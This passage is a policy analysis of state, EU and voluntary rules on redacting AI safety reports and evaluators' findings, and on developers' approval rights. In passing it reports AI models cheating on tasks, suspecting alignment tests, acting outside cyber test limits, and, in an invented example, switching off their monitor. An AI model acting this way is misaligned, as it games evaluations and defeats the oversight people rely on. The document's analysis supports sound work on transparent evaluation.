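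Until AISI publishes such rules, someone could answer part of the question by asking DSIT only for the comments OpenAI sent on drafts of the Astra report. These should take much less time to find than every agreement with 14 organisations. The department might withhold the comments, but its reply would still show whether there were any, unless it also had grounds to refuse to confirm or deny that it held them.

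## Laws, standards and commitments on redaction

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to publish certain safety documents, and let them redact those documents for specific reasons. A developer that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text. The same rule would be useful for reports by evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research, but the laws apply almost entirely to documents that developers publish. What an evaluator may publish on its own website still depends on its contract.

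### Documents that developers must publish

California enacted SB 53 in 2025. Its section on redaction, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and discloses the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can include this information in its system card.

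The developer may redact these documents where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. Commercial sensitivity is not a listed reason, so a developer that wanted to hide a launch date or a customer's name would have to argue that it was a trade secret. An NDA isn't a sufficient reason either, because it is a contract and not a federal or state law.

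The list also covers only the developer's own trade secrets. If a system card quoted a question from SecureBio's private test set, the developer could not remove it as SecureBio's trade secret. The developer would probably have to cite public safety, which would justify removing a question about growing a pathogen but not a harmless one that SecureBio wants to keep out of training data.

The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, with a footnote giving a reason for each of five redacted passages, shows roughly what this could look like. The developer only has to describe a redaction as far as the reason for it allows. A developer could therefore give a vague description and claim that a more specific one would reveal the redacted information, and readers could not check this.

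The developer must keep the redacted information for five years. The redaction rule does not give readers or regulators a right to see it, but a developer that was later investigated could not properly claim to have thrown it away.

New York's rule, in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is almost word for word the same. The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amended version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

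Under the New York law, if a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document", the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A system card with an unexplained redaction is arguably not compliant. Readers cannot sue under the Act because it does not create a private right to do so.

Neither redaction rule covers a report that METR publishes on its own website, because METR is not a frontier developer and does not publish the report to comply with either law. The developer's contract with METR can therefore allow the developer to remove passages for reasons other than those in the rules, without describing the removals or keeping the original draft.

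### Illinois and the auditor's report

Illinois has gone furthest towards regulating how AI developers handle reports written by outsiders. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes following its own framework. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and explain what kind of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

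The developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy "with appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving the report, so it cannot veto publication or delay it indefinitely. OpenAI has not published any contract wording that gives evaluators either protection.

The Act does not define "appropriate", but it applies the same redaction rule as California and New York to any document that a developer publishes to comply with the section, including the audit report. On that reading, the developer needs one of the listed reasons for each redaction and has to describe it. A developer might argue that "appropriate" gives it more freedom, but that argument is weak because the Act refers to the general rule again when it deals with officials' access to the report.

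The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of the documents it has redacted for publication. It can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose confidentiality requirements.

State officials may see less than the auditor. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. If they ask for access, they again receive the report with redactions under the Act. A separate provision exempts any unredacted copy they hold from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so legislators evidently expected officials might sometimes obtain one. Illinois exempts the full audit report without a public interest test, whereas in Britain someone who asked for the missing part of an AISI report could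 argue that the public interest favoured disclosure.

The Illinois rule does not require the auditor to check the developer's redactions, so the published report can carry the auditor's signature even though the developer has blacked out some of the text. A reader might reasonably assume that the auditor agreed to the redactions. An auditor that had read both versions could apply METR's four tests for redactions and add a short statement on whether the removals were justified.

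The Act also does not regulate drafts. The 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, and the audit provisions do not prevent the developer from reading earlier versions and asking for changes. If the auditor softens a finding at that stage, the developer has made no redaction that it would have to describe.

The largest gap is in what the audit covers, because an auditor could, without testing the model, find that a developer had fully followed its framework. The Act leaves METR's measurements of a model's abilities and Apollo Research's tests for deception under the existing contracts unless they become part of the audit report.

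A federal law could eventually replace these arrangements. Illinois lets developers comply with a designated federal standard instead if it requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. The Act does not separately require the federal standard to have an equivalent rule on redaction.

### California's two auditor laws

In September 2026, California passed two laws about auditors of AI systems. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors.

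Under the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated organisation, which acts as the evaluator, may redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It has to describe each redaction and keep the original information for five years. The developer has no role in these redactions, so the rule does not protect evaluators when a developer redacts their reports.

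But the rule applies to an annual report that the organisation submits to the state about its own methods, changes in its funding or governance that could affect its independence, and changes to its original application. The report does not have to include the organisation's findings about any developer's model. The wording is slightly broader than in SB 53 because it protects "trade secrets" without specifying whose, so an organisation could use it to protect a developer's secret as well as its own test questions.

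SB 813 may affect publication more through its rules on independence. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating organisations. It must consider whether an organisation is free from the assessed company's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations", including through safeguards in its contracts. The agency could decide that an evaluator whose client can block a report is not independent enough. A developer would argue that a veto over publication still leaves the evaluator free to reach any conclusion. The agency could settle the question by addressing approval rights in its criteria.

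SB 813 explicitly states that developers do not have to hire a designated organisation. They may still want to, because a court considering whether an AI system caused harm can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. An organisation that loses its designation would therefore have less to offer clients, which gives the agency some influence over contract terms.

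AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors but appears to do less about publication. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a register of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The summary mentions no duty to publish the report and no rule about redacting it.

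An earlier version of the bill would have banned auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The summary of the final version no longer mentions this ban. Without the ban, the state would not add its own penalty for disclosure, but auditors' contracts could still impose the same restriction.

SB 813 defines an AI audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If the state applies the same definition to the register, METR could test a model's time horizon without registering, because that test does not assess compliance.

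### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each covered model, with redactions only where national security law requires them.

The public gets only a summary, and only when publication is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Signatories may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The exception for commercial information is broader than the trade-secret exception in the American laws, and the code does not require companies to describe each removal. European readers may therefore learn less than Californian readers about what is missing. The European regulator still learns more than Illinois's regulator does.

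Under the code, signatories also send the AI Office any available reports by independent external evaluators. The evaluators are meant to keep control over the publication of their findings, but the code does not override existing confidentiality obligations, such as a contract clause that lets the developer approve an evaluator's publications.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who may redact | Accepted reasons | Must the redaction be described? | Who has the full version | Does it cover an evaluator's own report? |
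|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as the reason allows | The developer, for five years | No |
| SB 315, audit report | The developer | The same, if the general rule applies | Yes, on the same condition | The developer, for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years | Only the required compliance audit |
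| SB 813 | The designated organisation | Similar, but not limited to the developer's secrets | Yes, as far as the reason allows | The organisation, for five years | Only its annual report about itself |
| AB 1405 | No rule in the summary | None listed | No rule in the summary | The audited company receives the report | It regulates auditors, but the summary mentions no duty to publish |
| EU code | The developer, in its public summary | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | No | The AI Office | Evaluators keep control, subject to confidentiality obligations |

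### One finding under two laws

The earlier invented sentence illustrates these differences: "The developer trained this checkpoint with a method called Lantern, and in 12 of 40 runs the model switched off its monitor, so we consider monitoring alone an inadequate safeguard." Suppose first that only SB 53 applies and the evaluator's contract gives the developer an approval right.

1. The evaluator sends its draft to the developer, which asks it to delete the whole sentence. SB 53 does not restrict this request. The evaluator agrees, and publishes its report without a mark.
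2. The developer launches the model and publishes a system card. If the evaluator's test was part of the company's own risk assessment, the card has to summarise the result. The developer writes, "In outside testing, the model occasionally interfered with monitoring."
3. The developer has now left out the name of the method, the number of runs and the evaluator's judgement. It has not redacted any of them, because it wrote a summary that never contained them. It therefore does not have to explain what is missing.

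If the developer had copied the evaluator's sentence into the card and blacked out "Lantern", it would have had to add a note such as "name of a training method, removed as a trade secret". Blacking out "12 of 40" would have been harder to justify, since a count of failures is not obviously a trade secret. SB 53 therefore requires more explanation from a developer that quotes its evaluator than from one that paraphrases.

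The paraphrase still has to be honest, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. "Occasionally" understates failures in 12 of 40 runs, which is 30%. Whether the sentence breaks the law would depend on whether the failures bear on catastrophic risk, and the developer could defend itself by showing that it wrote the sentence in good faith and that the wording was reasonable.

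The example has to change slightly for Illinois, where the finding must be relevant to compliance. Suppose the developer's framework promises that staff will investigate every run in which a model switches off its monitor. In early 2029, the auditor finds that staff investigated only 3 of the 12 such runs. The auditor quotes the evaluator's sentence in its report and describes the other nine runs as a material deviation.

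1. The auditor reads the evaluator's original report, including the name "Lantern", in a room at the developer's office. The developer does not allow it to take notes.
2. The developer receives the finished audit report on March 1, 2029. It has until March 31 to publish a redacted copy and a summary, and it must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state agency.
3. The developer blacks out "Lantern" and describes it as the name of a training method, removed as a trade secret.
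4. It also wants to remove "12 of 40" and "3 of the 12", on the ground that these numbers would show an attacker how weak its monitoring is. Cybersecurity is one of the accepted reasons, so the developer has to argue that removing the numbers is necessary to protect it. If it has since fixed the monitor, the argument is poor.
5. The developer publishes the report with both redactions described. It must keep the full copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five more years.

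Even if the developer wrongly removes the numbers in step 4, readers know that numbers are missing and what reason the developer gave. They can still read that the auditor found a deviation and that the evaluator considered monitoring inadequate, because no accepted reason seems to justify removing either judgement. Under SB 53, they might never have learned that the evaluator wrote the sentence.

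The attorney general could ask why publishing a count of failed runs would threaten the company's cybersecurity, but would have the same redacted copy as everyone else and would probably need to open an investigation to get the count.

### Voluntary standards

Outside these laws, developers and evaluators can agree on their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Such a standard binds a developer only if the developer adopts it or signs a contract that includes it.

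The developers' own documents contain much more about how to test models than about who may publish the results. In its August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum lists independence of judgement among the features of a good assessment and recommends "comprehensive results reporting" that is open about limitations and uncertainty. The report does not specify whether assessors should report to the developer or to the public, and it sets no rule on publication rights, no time limit for reviewing a draft and no duty to disclose edits.

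The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents the 2025 report as a description of what its members do or have considered, not as a set of standards. It says that protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercially sensitive information need further work.

In May 2026 OpenAI published advice on what an evaluation report should contain. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports on frontier systems disclose:

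- the claim that the evaluation tests
- the content of the tasks
- the model, tools and safeguards that the evaluator tested
- the budget, including attempts, time and cost
- the methods used to bring out the model's full ability
- checks for cheating, refusals and other problems that could distort the result

The playbook makes a good case that readers need these details. It cites METR's tests of GPT-5.4, in which METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after it stopped counting successes that came from cheating. In tests by AISI, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, so a score reported without the budget could be badly misleading.

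Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-5.5 is an even clearer example. The model answered questions correctly even though it had been led to believe that a high score might block its release, which suggests that it was not hiding its abilities. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. OpenAI points out that this suspicion limits what can be concluded from the correct answers.

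All of OpenAI's recommendations for these reports are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The playbook does not say who decides whether a concern justifies leaving something out, or recommend that the evaluator disclose the omission. Under OpenAI's published contract terms, outputs from an unreleased model are confidential, so a developer could cite confidentiality to remove the kind of figure that the playbook praises Apollo for reporting. The playbook's list of things to disclose also omits whether the developer reviewed the draft and what changed as a result.

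In August 2026, OpenAI announced another review of outside testing after two evaluators reported that its models had acted outside the limits of their cyber tests. OpenAI said it would examine how it agrees on the scope of an evaluation, handles requests for internet access, sets conditions for stopping a test and learns about incidents. It also promised to bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other developers. The subjects it listed are sensible priorities after a security failure, but they do not include publication rights. The meetings would be a convenient place to discuss those rights because they would include most of the organisations that sign evaluation contracts.

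Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, provides for regular risk reports and, in certain circumstances, for outside experts to review them with few or no redactions. This provision covers what reviewers can read but not what they can publish. METR had an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report in spring 2026, but Anthropic could still veto its review.

### Evaluators inside the company

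In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of its three proposals was to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

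An embedded evaluator could watch how a company uses its models internally, which METR has argued is necessary for detecting some kinds of misbehaviour. But the evaluator might still need permission to publish, and neither company's commitment to embedding settles by itself whether they would. This matters more than it does for an ordinary test, where an outside evaluator can repeat many of its measurements on the public version of a model. Studies of a company's internal systems can't be repeated that way, and almost everything the evaluator learns would count as confidential under OpenAI's published terms.

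OpenAI has already accepted a workable arrangement in which the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident on its premises could warn readers about important removals. If embedded evaluators have the same terms, the public will at least learn when a company has withheld a serious finding. Under the terms in OpenAI's contract excerpts, however, the company could stop evaluators from publishing at all.

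Embedded evaluators also need a rule for problems that come up between reports. When a tester evaluates one model and writes one report, readers can ask what happened to it, but someone who spends a year inside a company may see a dozen worrying incidents and write about three. A contract could require a public report at fixed intervals, much as Illinois requires annual audits, so that readers would notice if one were missing.

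### How much control developers need

Developers have good reasons to read a draft. The Frontier Model Forum warns that details about a safeguard could help someone defeat it, and that some tests are hard for outsiders to repeat without exposing a company's intellectual property. Illinois accepted part of this argument when it allowed developers to stop auditors from copying or removing documents.

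Developer review can also make results more accurate. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the software around it could condense earlier work and keep the relevant parts. An evaluator that used software without this feature would underestimate the model, and OpenAI's engineers would be well placed to notice. This is a strong reason to let developers comment before publication, especially since the mistake would make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

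However, neither argument requires an approval right, because redactions and comments would serve both purposes. If the developer and the evaluator still disagree about the right software, the evaluator can publish its score along with the developer's objection, which gives readers more information than either view alone.

The state laws already limit the reasons for which developers can redact their own safety documents and require them to describe each removal. This makes it harder to argue that narrower redaction rights are impractical for external evaluations. An evaluation contract could use the laws' wording to define the narrow redaction rights that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes.

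A developer knows what is in its own documents and can leave secrets out from the start, whereas an evaluator may reveal one without realising it. The developer may also need more time to check an unfamiliar draft than a statute or standard contract would allow. These are reasons to give the developer a proper chance to read the text, and perhaps a short extension when it has identified a specific secret, but not a veto.

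A contract that copied the state rule would still need one addition. The state laws let the developer decide whether its own redaction is necessary, and they don't require anyone outside the company to check before publication. The evaluator has read the redacted passage and can judge whether the redaction is justified. The contract could let the evaluator add one sentence to any redaction it considers unjustified, saying that it disagrees without revealing what the passage said.
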